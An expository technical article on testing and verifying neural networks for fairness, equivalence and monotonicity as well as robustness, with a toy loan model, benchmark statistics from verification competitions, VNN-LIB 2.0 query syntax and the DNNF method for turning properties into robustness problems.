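# Testing neural networks for fairness, equivalence and other properties beyond adversarial robustness

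## What fairness, equivalence and robustness properties say

Neural network verification and testing check whether a trained network meets a stated requirement. These checks are needed because a network learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and one that does well on those examples may still behave badly elsewhere. The field grew up around one such failure, in which a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can alter the answer of an otherwise accurate classifier. Most verification work still concerns robustness to small changes like this, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. But people who use networks also care about other properties. A bank may want to know whether its credit model treats applicants differently because of their sex, and an engineer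 who has compressed a network to fit on a phone may want to know whether it still behaves like the original.

For these purposes a network is a function f that takes a list of numbers z and returns a list of numbers f(z). Inside, it alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, written argmax f(z). A property, in the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe as typical for verifiers, pairs a condition P on inputs with a condition Q on outputs. It holds if

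P(z) implies Q(f(z)), for every input z.

One example property comes from ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. If another aircraft is directly ahead and closing, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

A toy lender makes the definitions below concrete. Its network takes an applicant's income x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a group label g, which is either 0 or 1. It computes

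h = ReLU(x − 0.5 + 0.1g)

and approves the loan if h is above 0.2. Applicants in group 0 therefore need an income above 0.7, and applicants in group 1 an income above 0.6. (To put this in argmax form, add a second output fixed at 0.2 and count a tie as a denial.)

### Robustness

Local robustness concerns one chosen input. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define a network as locally robust at z, for a distance ε, if

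class(z′) = class(z), for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε.

Here class(z) is the class the network picks for z, and the double bars measure distance, often as the largest change to any single number in z. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) compares class(z′) with the correct label instead of with class(z), so a network that misclassifies z cannot count as robust there.

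The loan network is locally robust at income 0.3 when income can change by up to 0.1. The score h is zero for every income from 0.2 to 0.4 in both groups, so the network denies all of these applications. With the same allowed change, the network is not robust at income 0.65 in group 1. It approves the application at 0.65, where h is 0.25, but denies the one at 0.55, where h is 0.15.

Extending this to the whole input space by requiring any two nearby inputs to get the same class is too strict. Somewhere between an income the network denies and one it approves, there are two nearby incomes with different decisions. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) therefore points out that only a network that gives everyone the same decision can pass. Researchers have addressed this in different ways. Fukuda and colleagues bound the score instead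 of comparing classes, requiring inputs within ε of each other to produce outputs within δ of each other. The loan network satisfies this version with ε and δ both at 0.1, because h never changes faster than income does and g cannot change by 0.1. Athavale and colleagues still compare classes, but only where the network assigns one of the two inputs its class with confidence above a threshold, which allows nearby inputs to get different classes near the boundary.

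### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Fairness requirements single out protected attributes, meaning inputs such as sex or race that should not affect the decision. Write an applicant as (r, s), where s holds the protected attributes and r everything else. A network is free of individual discrimination if

class(r, s) = class(r, s′), for every r and every pair of values s and s′.

Two inputs that differ only in protected attributes and get different decisions form a discriminatory pair. A single pair violates the fairness requirement, and the loan network has many. At income 0.65, h is 0.15 for group 0 and 0.25 for group 1, so the network approves only the applicant in group 1. The same happens at every income above 0.6 and up to 0.7. The robustness result at income 0.3 does not reveal these pairs, because the network denies both groups at that income.

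Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call this requirement causal fairness, because a tester can experiment by changing only the race on an application and seeing whether the output changes. Their score is the fraction of inputs for which such a change alters the decision. For the loan network, the score is 10 percent if all incomes are counted equally. Boetius and Leue call the requirement dependency fairness, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses the name counterfactual fairness for a version in which a fixed rule swaps the protected value.

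Small changes to the formula can change whether a network passes. Athavale and colleagues give a general definition of global fairness that also lets the unprotected inputs differ by up to ε. Without a confidence threshold, this definition has the boundary problem again. A lender that ignored g and approved everyone above 0.7 would fail it for ε = 0.02, because a group 0 applicant at 0.705 gets a loan and a group 1 applicant at 0.695 does not. Wurm also treats a stricter property, non-interference, under which the protected input may not affect the output numbers at all. At income 0.9 the loan network approves both groups, so there is no discriminatory pair, but h is 0.4 for one group and 0.5 for the other, so non-interference fails. Wurm considers exact non-interference the wrong requirement for a trained network, because such a network will usually violate it by a margin too small to matter.

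Group fairness compares rates. Its simplest form is demographic parity:

Pr(approve | g = 0) = Pr(approve | g = 1).

Suppose incomes in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The loan network then approves 30 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, so it violates parity. US regulators of employment discrimination use a looser test, the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as a stricter form of this rule. Group 0's approval rate is only 75 percent of group 1's, so the network fails the weaker rule too.

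A group score can miss individual discrimination entirely. Galhotra and colleagues note that the gap in rates is zero if a program favours one group in some cases and the other group in equally many. The gap is also zero in their example of a lender that approves a random 30 percent of one group and the wealthiest 30 percent of the other. The same can happen with the loan network. If no real applicant earns between 0.6 and 0.7 and incomes otherwise follow the same distribution in both groups, the approval rates match even though the discriminatory pairs still exist.

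A lender can also approve groups at different rates without discriminating between individuals. If g is removed from the formula, the lender cannot discriminate between individuals on that ground. But if group 1's incomes are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and group 0's from 0 to 1, it approves 37.5 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's 2016 software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery. It did not explicitly consider race, but its other inputs correlated with race, and it often left out minority neighbourhoods. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that ignoring a protected attribute fails as a safeguard because other features can often be used to predict it. Boetius and Leue call their own definition overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it just by withholding the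 attribute.

Hardt and colleagues are no kinder to demographic parity. It permits a bank to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages agree, and it forbids a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

Pr(approve | g = 0, Y = y) = Pr(approve | g = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

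where Y records whether the applicant in fact repays. A perfect predictor always passes. The price is that someone must know Y, which for a loan the bank never made is often impossible.

### Equivalence

Engineers alter networks after testing them, for instance by pruning weights so that a network runs on a small device, and then need to know whether the altered network still behaves like the one they tested. Narodytska and colleagues define equivalence strictly, as f₁(z) = f₂(z) for every input. Hardly any compressed network would pass, and later work relaxes the demand. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, state the two usual versions for a set of inputs X:

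- ε-equivalence: ‖f₁(z) − f₂(z)‖ < ε, for every z in X.
- Top-1 equivalence: argmax f₁(z) = argmax f₂(z), for every z in X.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that predict a quantity and top-1 equivalence for classifiers. The loan example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a compressed copy drops the 0.1g term, computing ReLU(x − 0.5) for everyone, and keeps the threshold of 0.2. Its score differs from the original's by at most 0.1, and by exactly 0.1 for group 1 at incomes of 0.5 and above. Because the inequality is strict, the two networks are ε-equivalent only for ε above 0.1. Their decisions differ only for group 1 at incomes above 0.6 and up to 0.7, the same band as before, so they are not top-1 equivalent over the whole input space. If X includes only incomes up to 0.6, top-1 equivalence holds.

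Neither version of equivalence implies the other. A copy that doubled both the score and the threshold would make the same decisions as the original, but its score would differ from the original's by as much as 0.6. A failure of equivalence can also be an improvement. In the compressed copy, the change that breaks equivalence removes all the discriminatory pairs.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) points out that approximate "equivalences" need not be transitive. If two successive compressions each shift the score by slightly under ε, both steps pass the check, but the final network's score may differ from the original's by almost 2ε.

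### Monotonicity

A credit score should not fall because the applicant earns more. For a chosen input i, monotonicity is the requirement that

zᵢ ≤ z′ᵢ implies f(z) ≤ f(z′), for all z and z′ that agree on every other input.

This is Wurm's definition in slightly different notation. The loan network satisfies it for income, since within either group h never decreases as x grows.

The condition that the other inputs stay fixed is easy to omit. Boetius and Leue give a formula that orders the one input and leaves the others free. Under a literal reading, the loan network would fail the corresponding requirement for rising scores, because an applicant from group 1 with income 0.65 scores 0.25, while one from group 0 with income 0.68 scores only 0.18. That comparison mixes the effect of income with the effect of group, which the fairness definitions address.

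### Runs, regions and rates

Fairness, equivalence and robustness properties differ in how many runs of a network it takes to expose a violation, which inputs they cover, and whether they concern every one of those inputs or how often an outcome occurs.

| Property | What exposes a violation | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | one run, compared with a class fixed beforehand | a small region around one input |
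| No individual discrimination | two runs of one network | usually the whole input space |
| Monotonicity | two runs of one network | usually the whole input space |
| ε-equivalence, top-1 equivalence | one run of each of two networks | any region the tester chooses |
| Group fairness | rates over many runs | a population |

In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) define a k-safety property as one whose violation takes k runs to show. For example, a bank might require that a person with no income be refused a loan. This is an ordinary, one-run safety property, because a single approval violates it. The bank might also require that a person who is refused a loan still be refused if their income falls. This is a 2-safety property, because neither decision is wrong by itself. For a program that lands a simulated spacecraft,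 the researchers require that lowering the ground, which makes the task easier, should not reduce the number of successful landings. Because chance affects each game, they play ten games from each of the two starting positions, which makes this a 20-safety property.

Christakis and colleagues count robustness among the 2-safety properties because it compares an image with an altered version. For local robustness, though, the original image is fixed. Boetius and Leue explain that the tester then already knows which class to expect and can judge each altered input by running the network once. A second run becomes necessary when the reference input can be any input. Writers therefore often treat "global" and "several runs" as one idea. Cordeiro and colleagues, for example, reserve the word hyperproperty for requirements that cover any input, while Boetius and Leue use it for requirements that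 relate several runs. But a global requirement may need only one run, as does the rule about applicants with no income, which covers every such applicant. To check a two-run property with a tool built for one run, researchers can place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as a single network.

Group fairness does not fit the preceding description. No pair of applicants, or even a set of twenty, can refute demographic parity, because parity depends on how common each kind of applicant is. The same loan network can therefore satisfy parity in one town and violate it in another. Hardt and colleagues show that checking group fairness requires the joint distribution of the decision, the protected attribute and, for equalized odds, the true outcome. Analysts can estimate this distribution from samples without access to the network's weights.

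### Proofs, counterexamples and estimates

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. In VNN-LIB, the common language for writing verification queries, the user describes a violation of the property. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the verifier then either returns inputs that match the description or reports that none exist. A report that none exist is a proof if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false property. Unlike testing, the proof also covers inputs that nobody tried.

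A verification result applies to the mathematical object in the query, which may differ from the network in use. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. Roy and colleagues warn that a result for exact numbers may not hold for rounded ones. In the loan network, an applicant from group 0 with an income of exactly 0.7 scores exactly 0.2, so a rounding error in the last digit could decide whether the applicant gets the loan.

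A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because it consists of one input or a few, and anyone who can run the network can confirm it. Confirmation is sometimes necessary because many verifiers save time by working with a wider range of outputs than the network can produce, which leads to false alarms. Fukuda and colleagues describe this problem and the remedy, which is to run the network on the suspect inputs. A confirmed counterexample shows that a violation exists, but not how many people it affects. A falsifier, which is a tool that only searches for violations, proves nothing when it finds none. For example, twenty incomes drawn uniformly at random all miss the loan network's discriminatory band about 12 percent of the time, and they would nearly always miss a band a hundred times narrower.

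Testers can answer that last question with an estimate, which applies to the population they sampled and has a margin of error. If changing an applicant's race alters the decision for 13 percent of applicants, that is strong evidence of a widespread fault. But finding no such cases in a sample is weak evidence that no discriminatory pairs exist.

Every two-run property above is hard to prove in the worst case. Wurm shows that monotonicity, counterfactual fairness and non-interference are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same of top-1 equivalence. A given violation can be confirmed quickly, but every known method for ruling out all violations can take time that grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Wurm stresses that equal difficulty does not make the properties interchangeable, and a proof of one is no evidence for another.

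It is also unclear which inputs a requirement should cover. A requirement over the whole input space includes applicants who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of employment. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a requirement should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, which they call the data manifold, and that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known examples. The proof then covers only inputs near those examples and misses any discriminatory pair elsewhere.

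The known examples for fairness usually come from a few public tables in which each row is a person. Adult Census holds US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 applicants for bank credit, each labelled a good or bad risk. Bank Marketing records a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns and whether each client then opened a term deposit. Researchers commonly take sex, race or age as the protected attribute. The tables are convenient because the protected attribute has its own column, so a tester can change it and leave everything else the same. This is much harder with a photograph or a voice recording.

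## Surveys of tools and benchmarks: why robustness dominates

Developers test verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of trained networks paired with properties to prove or refute. The benchmarks in use therefore show which properties researchers have been trying to check. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) listed the benchmarks behind five verifiers, a recent competition and four other papers from the preceding two years. Its table has 17 benchmarks with 6,631 properties, not counting two sets that Shriver and colleagues built themselves.

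| Kind of property | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 6,099 | 92% |
| Two networks give nearly the same output | 314 | 5% |
| One network's output stays in a stated region | 216 | 3% |
| Behavior of a cruise control over time | 2 | under 0.1% |

None of these properties concerns fairness. Only four cover a network's whole input space, and nearly all the others apply to a limited region, usually the area around one example. All 314 comparisons of two networks come from the evaluation of one verifier, ReluDiff, which compared networks with copies that stored the weights less precisely.

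The totals exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. More than half of the robustness properties come from the evaluation of a single verifier, ERAN, and adding another image to such a set takes little work. Nine of the 17 benchmarks contain only robustness properties, and another three contain some. Fairness is absent partly because Shriver and colleagues surveyed general-purpose verifiers, while work on fairness had begun separately, for example with the tests that Galhotra and colleagues published in 2017.

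### The 2026 competition

The best current record is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, one withdrew, and the organisers used 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances.

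None of the 30 benchmarks concerns fairness, although at least one entrant could handle it. NNV's developers list fairness among the properties covered by their tool, which came fifth.

Robustness has a smaller share than it did in 2021. According to the organisers' descriptions, 11 of the 30 benchmarks test only robustness, in the broad sense that every input in a region around a known example must keep its class or, for an object detector, its detected object. Those 11 contain 2,227 instances, or 62 percent of the total. One benchmark, safeNLP, contains 1,080 of them, and without it the share would be 45 percent.

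Much of the rest concerns what one network may output. The ACAS Xu benchmark applies ten collision-avoidance rules to 45 networks. Another benchmark checks whether the settings that networks predict for a power grid can break limits on voltage and power flow. A third, cersyve, checks whether a network that certifies a controller as safe is right in every state the controlled system can reach within given bounds. A single run of the network can expose a violation of any of these properties.

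Two older benchmarks also include monotonicity. In NN4Sys, some networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. For certain pairs of inputs, the larger input must produce the larger output. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 instances. The other benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, contains networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity properties start from one recorded input and shift some of the values by 5 to 20 percent. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. Both benchmarks mix monotonicity with other properties, and the organisers give no separate counts.

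The 2026 competition added two sets of 50 instances each, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu. The organisers had not obtained descriptions of either set when they wrote their report. Judging by their names, one appears to test monotonicity and the other to compare ACAS Xu networks with the same structure but different weights. The results are below, with a dash where the organisers list none for a tool.

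| Tool | isomorphic_acasxu: proved | isomorphic_acasxu: violated | monotonic_acasxu: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

Every instance in monotonic_acasxu has a counterexample, so the set tests how well tools find violations but not how well they prove the property. The isomorphic set separates the tools better. Both sets are also easy because ACAS Xu networks are small, with only five inputs and 300 neurons. Together the sets received about 2 percent of the competition's computing time. Both were in the extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular track.

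The 46 proofs in the table should be treated with some caution. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Even then, the outcome can be ambiguous. On the 50 instances of a benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while PyRAT and vibecheck each reported 17 violations. At least one instance must have received opposite answers, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because a counterexample that meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001 earns full points but does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program could check.

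### Robustness needs only a labelled example

A tester needs an input, its correct class and a distance to write a robustness property, so a short script can turn a data set into thousands of properties. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark, for example, has 45 instances, which combine three networks, three images for each network and five distances. The ACAS Xu rules, by contrast, took expert knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could write these rules because each input has a physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft.

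A pixel has no comparable meaning. Nobody can define an image of a stop sign as a set of conditions on pixel values, so nobody can fully specify what a traffic-sign classifier should do. Text poses the same problem, and safeNLP illustrates the usual workaround. It checks classifiers for tasks such as recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Without a definition of such questions, safeNLP starts from labelled sentences and rewords each one in several ways. It converts each version into a list of 30 numbers, then draws the smallest box containing all the lists for one original sentence. The property requires the classifier to give every point in the box the right class. This is again robustness around a labelled example, although the box can also contain points that correspond to no sentence.

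The lack of specifications is a good explanation for why verifiers for image and text classifiers mostly check robustness. It does not explain why fairness and equivalence are rarely checked, because neither requires knowing the correct answer for any input. A discriminatory pair violates the fairness requirement regardless of which decision was right, so a tester only has to know which input feature is the protected attribute. For equivalence, the original network's output is the expected output.

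Fairness properties are demanding in a different way, because they usually cover the whole input space. Cersyve mentions whole-space coverage as a feature that sets its benchmark apart from most others, and its networks have between two and six inputs. This obstacle is easier to avoid for equivalence properties, which can cover a small region, as all 314 in the 2021 table do.

### Attack research came first

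Shriver and colleagues point out that robustness properties originated in research on adversarial attacks. Verification researchers could therefore use existing programs from that research to find violations. The most widely used method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an input in small steps towards a violation and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region.

SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then tries a basic method of proof. In the regular track it found 1,007 violations, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but managed only 544 proofs against 1,982. Two-thirds of its violations came from one benchmark, safeNLP, so the comparison depends heavily on that benchmark. The result still shows that anyone who works on robustness can start with a search that takes little compute and finds many of the violations.

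Attacks also help researchers choose benchmark instances of suitable difficulty. When the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of transformer-based image classifiers, it discarded images for which the PGD attack found a violation and images that a simple verifier could already handle. The remaining instances are hard to verify or falsify. A fairness benchmark needs a similar filter.

But attack methods can also test properties other than robustness. PGD can search for any violation whose closeness can be expressed as a number that changes smoothly enough to guide the search. The power-grid benchmark used it to set the difficulty of properties about voltage and power limits. In 2021 the available programs accepted only robustness problems, so Shriver and colleagues translated other properties into that form. The history of attacks therefore explains why robustness had a head start, but researchers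 have had ways to apply attacks to other properties for years.

### A query language for one network

A third explanation is that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the format used to write properties for competition benchmarks, allowed a query to refer to only one network, with one list of inputs and one list of outputs. The variable names were fixed (X0, X1 and so on for inputs, Y0, Y1 and so on for outputs). Benchmark writers therefore had no way to name a second applicant for a fairness property, or a compressed network alongside the original for an equivalence property.

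Researchers got around this by merging two networks, or two copies of one, into a single file before verification. Roy and colleagues object to this workaround for two reasons. A verifier cannot detect that the two halves of the merged file are copies, so it cannot reuse results from one half for the other. The merged file also differs from the one that people will run. Other benchmarks used similar workarounds. The power-grid benchmark built sines and cosines into the network itself because the format could not express them.

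The VNN-LIB format was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line to write in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, announced its release on the mailing list *vnn-list* on 14 December 2025. The new version lets a query declare several networks and give names to their inputs and outputs. After an opening line that states the version, a fairness query for the toy lender of the previous section could read:

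```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output P real [1]))

(declare-network loan_copy
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output Q real [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.0))
(assert (== B[0] A[0]))
(assert (== A[1] 0.0))
(assert (== B[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 0.2))
(assert (> Q[0] 0.2))
```

A and B are two applicants, each described by an income in position 0 and a group in position 1. P and Q are their scores. The first three assertions give both applicants the same income, between 0 and 1, and the next two put A in group 0 and B in group 1. The last two describe the violation, in which the network denies A and approves B. A verifier could return any income in the lender's discriminatory band, such as 0.65. If it reported that no such inputs exist, a second query with the decisions swapped would be needed to rule out discrimination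 in the other direction.

The line with "equal-to" states that both declarations refer to the same file, so a verifier can share calculations between them. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much faster. They give monotonicity as an example, which for the lender would mean giving both applicants the same group, giving A the lower income and asking for a higher score for A. A second keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights. It is suitable for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version, and it is one reason to think that isomorphic_acasxu is about equivalence.

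Version 2.0 also allows conditions on values inside a network and requires query writers to specify the type of number they mean. In the example, "real" means the verifier may calculate with exact numbers instead of rounded ones. Queries still cannot express group fairness, because they cannot express rates.

Benchmark authors adopted version 2.0 quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track were available in it, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in it. Tool support is still incomplete. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered unsupported content. Only four of the 13 tools solved any instance of isomorphic_acasxu, and only five solved any of monotonic_acasxu. The organisers intend to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

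The old format clearly made properties that involve several runs of a network harder to state, but it did not rule them out. NN4Sys included monotonicity in version 1.0, and ReluDiff could compare pairs of networks by 2020. The new format also did not bring in a fairness benchmark in its first year, but this is weak evidence because authors had only about six months between the release and the end of the proposal period in June 2026.

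Even in VNN-LIB 2.0, each query is a list of conditions on individual numbers, so a researcher who wants to check a property around every row of a data set needs a program to write the queries. CAISAR, a verification platform, provides a language in which a user can define a named property once and apply it to any model file and any table of examples. Cordeiro and colleagues show a specification that defines robustness, loads a network and a data set, sets the distance to 0.01 and asks for the property at every example, in a few dozen lines. CAISAR can translate one such specification for many verifiers, and it could handle several networks before VNN-LIB could.

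Its language does not record list sizes in a way that would reveal a mismatch before verification starts. A rival language, Vehicle, catches such mistakes but works with far fewer verifiers. Both languages make a known requirement easier to write down, but they do not help a user who does not know what to require of an image classifier.

### Who builds the benchmarks and the verifiers

The competition's rules may reinforce existing habits, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and have little reason to choose properties that their own tools cannot process. Verifier developers also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. There is no direct evidence that anyone voted against fairness or equivalence, and every benchmark proposed in 2026 received at least one vote.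 A simpler possibility is that fairness researchers have not proposed a fairness benchmark.

Building a verifier used to be another obstacle, because a competitive tool took a specialised group years to build. The runner-up in 2026 suggests that it now takes much less work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built that tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and solved 3,108 instances against 3,164. The organisers judged none of its answers incorrect. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 489.3 points.

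Vibecheck, though developed quickly, was not limited to robustness. It also solved all 50 instances of monotonic_acasxu and 38 of the 50 in isomorphic_acasxu. However, Bak had years of experience with verifiers, and most of the tool's techniques come from published work. The agent made it easier to turn known methods into fast, working code. The 2026 competition offered few or no instances for fairness and equivalence, so a developer with the same agent would first have to assemble a benchmark for those properties.

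## Turning other properties into robustness questions

Shriver and colleagues applied robustness attacks to other properties by changing the network instead of the attack programs. Their tool, DNNF (deep neural network falsifier), takes a network and a property and builds a two-class classifier that outputs the second class exactly when its input violates the property. Ordinary attack programs can then search for a violation.

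There is a strong case for reusing robustness tools this way. Attack programs are fast, and they run on networks that many verifiers cannot handle. The translation is exact, so the new classifier has a misclassified input if and only if the original network violates the property. It works for any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which by Shriver and colleagues' count includes every property in 16 of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed. Verifiers can use the translation too, since a proof about the new classifier is also a proof about the original network. *DNNV* (2021) describes a framework that translates properties for verifiers with narrow input formats, such as MIPVerify, which accepts only local robustness properties.

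### From a property to a two-class network

DroNet, one of the networks in the 2021 study, steers a small drone. It takes a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image and predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. A sensible requirement is that the steering angle stays within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1. DNNF translates this requirement as follows.

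1. It negates the property. A violation is an image for which the collision probability is at most 0.1 and the angle is either below −5 or above 5.
2. It splits the negated property at each "or", which leaves lists of conditions that must all hold together. DroNet's requirement produces two lists, one for steering too far in each direction. DNNF builds a separate classifier for each list, and a violation found in either one violates the original property.
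3. It rewrites every condition in the form a·v ≤ b, where v contains the network's outputs and inputs, a contains a weight for each of them, and b is a constant.
4. It adds a prefix, which is a single layer in front of the network. Attack programs can then search a standard box in which every number t runs from 0 to 1, and the prefix converts each t to the allowed range by computing lower + (upper − lower)t. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, so its prefix changes nothing.
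5. It adds a suffix, which is two layers behind the network. The first layer computes how far each condition is from holding, and the second adds up the results:

s = ReLU(a₁·v − b₁) + ReLU(a₂·v − b₂) + …

6. It gives the classifier a second output that is always 0, and runs the attacks.

No term in s can be negative, so s is zero only if every condition on the list holds, which means that the input violates the property. The classifier picks its first class when s is above zero and its second class when s is zero. An attack program that searches for a way to change the class therefore searches for an input that makes s zero.

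### Two applicants in one network

Fairness needs one more step, because a discriminatory pair consists of two applicants and an attack program searches for one input. The remedy is the side-by-side pair of copies mentioned in the first section, called a product network. For the toy lender, both copies receive the same income x, while the group label is fixed at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other. The two scores are

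h0 = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h1 = ReLU(x − 0.4).

The lender discriminates against group 0 if h0 is at most 0.2 and h1 is above 0.2. Leaving aside for a moment the difference between "above" and "at least", the suffix computes

s = ReLU(h0 − 0.2) + ReLU(0.2 − h1).

The first term is positive when the applicant from group 0 gets the loan, and the second is positive when the applicant from group 1 falls short of the threshold.

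| Income | h0 | h1 | s | If income rises slightly, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | stays the same |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | falls |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | stays at 0 (violation) |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | rises |

Attacks such as PGD follow the slope of s. Suppose an attack starts at an income of 0.55 and moves in steps of 0.02. Because s falls as income rises, the attack moves to 0.57, 0.59 and then 0.61, where the lender denies group 0 and approves group 1. An attack that starts at 0.80 moves down and reaches the discriminatory band from above. But an attack that starts at 0.30 never moves, because both scores are zero there and stay zero after any small change in income, which makes the gradient zero.

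All starting points below 0.4 have this problem. With small steps, an attack that starts from a random income between 0 and 1 therefore succeeds 60 percent of the time, whereas a random guess lands in the discriminatory band only 10 percent of the time. Restarting makes failure much rarer, since ten random starts would all fail only about once in 10,000 tries. A larger network can have flat areas too, but nobody knows in advance how much of the input space they cover.

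The formula for s also gives a false alarm at the edge of the band. At an income of exactly 0.6, h1 is exactly 0.2 and the lender denies both applicants, yet s is zero. DNNF avoids this by replacing "above 0.2" with "at least the next number above 0.2 that the computer can represent". In 32-bit arithmetic, that number is larger by about 0.000000015. Shriver and colleagues point out that this step is valid for the rounded numbers computers use but not for exact real numbers, which have no "next" number. Their proof that the translation is exact therefore does not carry over directly to verifiers that calculate with exact numbers.

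Testing for discrimination against group 1 requires a second classifier. Its sum never falls below 0.1, because there is no income at which an applicant from group 0 would get a loan and one from group 1 would not. An attack on this classifier would fail from every starting point.

It matters that the two copies share one income. If each copy had its own, the property would need an extra condition that the two incomes are equal. The suffix would then include the distance between them as an extra term, and an attack would succeed only if it made them exactly equal. The DNNF program would also reject this version because it requires the allowed inputs to form a box, although the underlying algorithm has no such requirement.

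Equivalence works in much the same way, with two different networks receiving the same input. With ten classes, two networks can disagree on the top class in 90 ways, so top-1 equivalence splits into 90 robustness problems.

Product networks are older than DNNF. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks, used two side-by-side copies of a network to check global robustness, but could prove it only for small networks.

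### The 2021 experiment

Shriver and colleagues compared six falsifiers with four general-purpose verifiers: Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Five of the falsifiers were adversarial attacks, which DNNF made usable for the new properties. The sixth, TensorFuzz, generates inputs at random and checks the results. Each job could use up to eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory for up to an hour. Because PGD starts from random points, the researchers restarted it until it succeeded or ran out of time. They ran each of the other attacks once.

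| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by falsifiers | Violations found by verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (steering a car) | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| MNIST (recognising digits) | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet (steering a drone) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The DAVE problems apply 50 properties to each of two networks, and most of the falsifiers' lead over the verifiers comes from the larger one. On the smaller network, which has 10,277 neurons, Neurify found 33 violations and ran out of time on the other 17 problems. The falsifiers found violations in those 33 problems and in some or all of the other 17. No verifier found a violation in the larger network, which has 82,669 neurons, and Neurify ran out of memory on it. The falsifiers must have found at least 32 violations there, and their median time was 20.7 seconds, barely more than the 20.2 seconds on the smaller network.

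DroNet is larger still, with more than 475,000 neurons. The four verifiers could not check it because none of them supported its connections that skip over layers, not because of its size. PGD and a similar attack, the basic iterative method, found violations of all ten properties.

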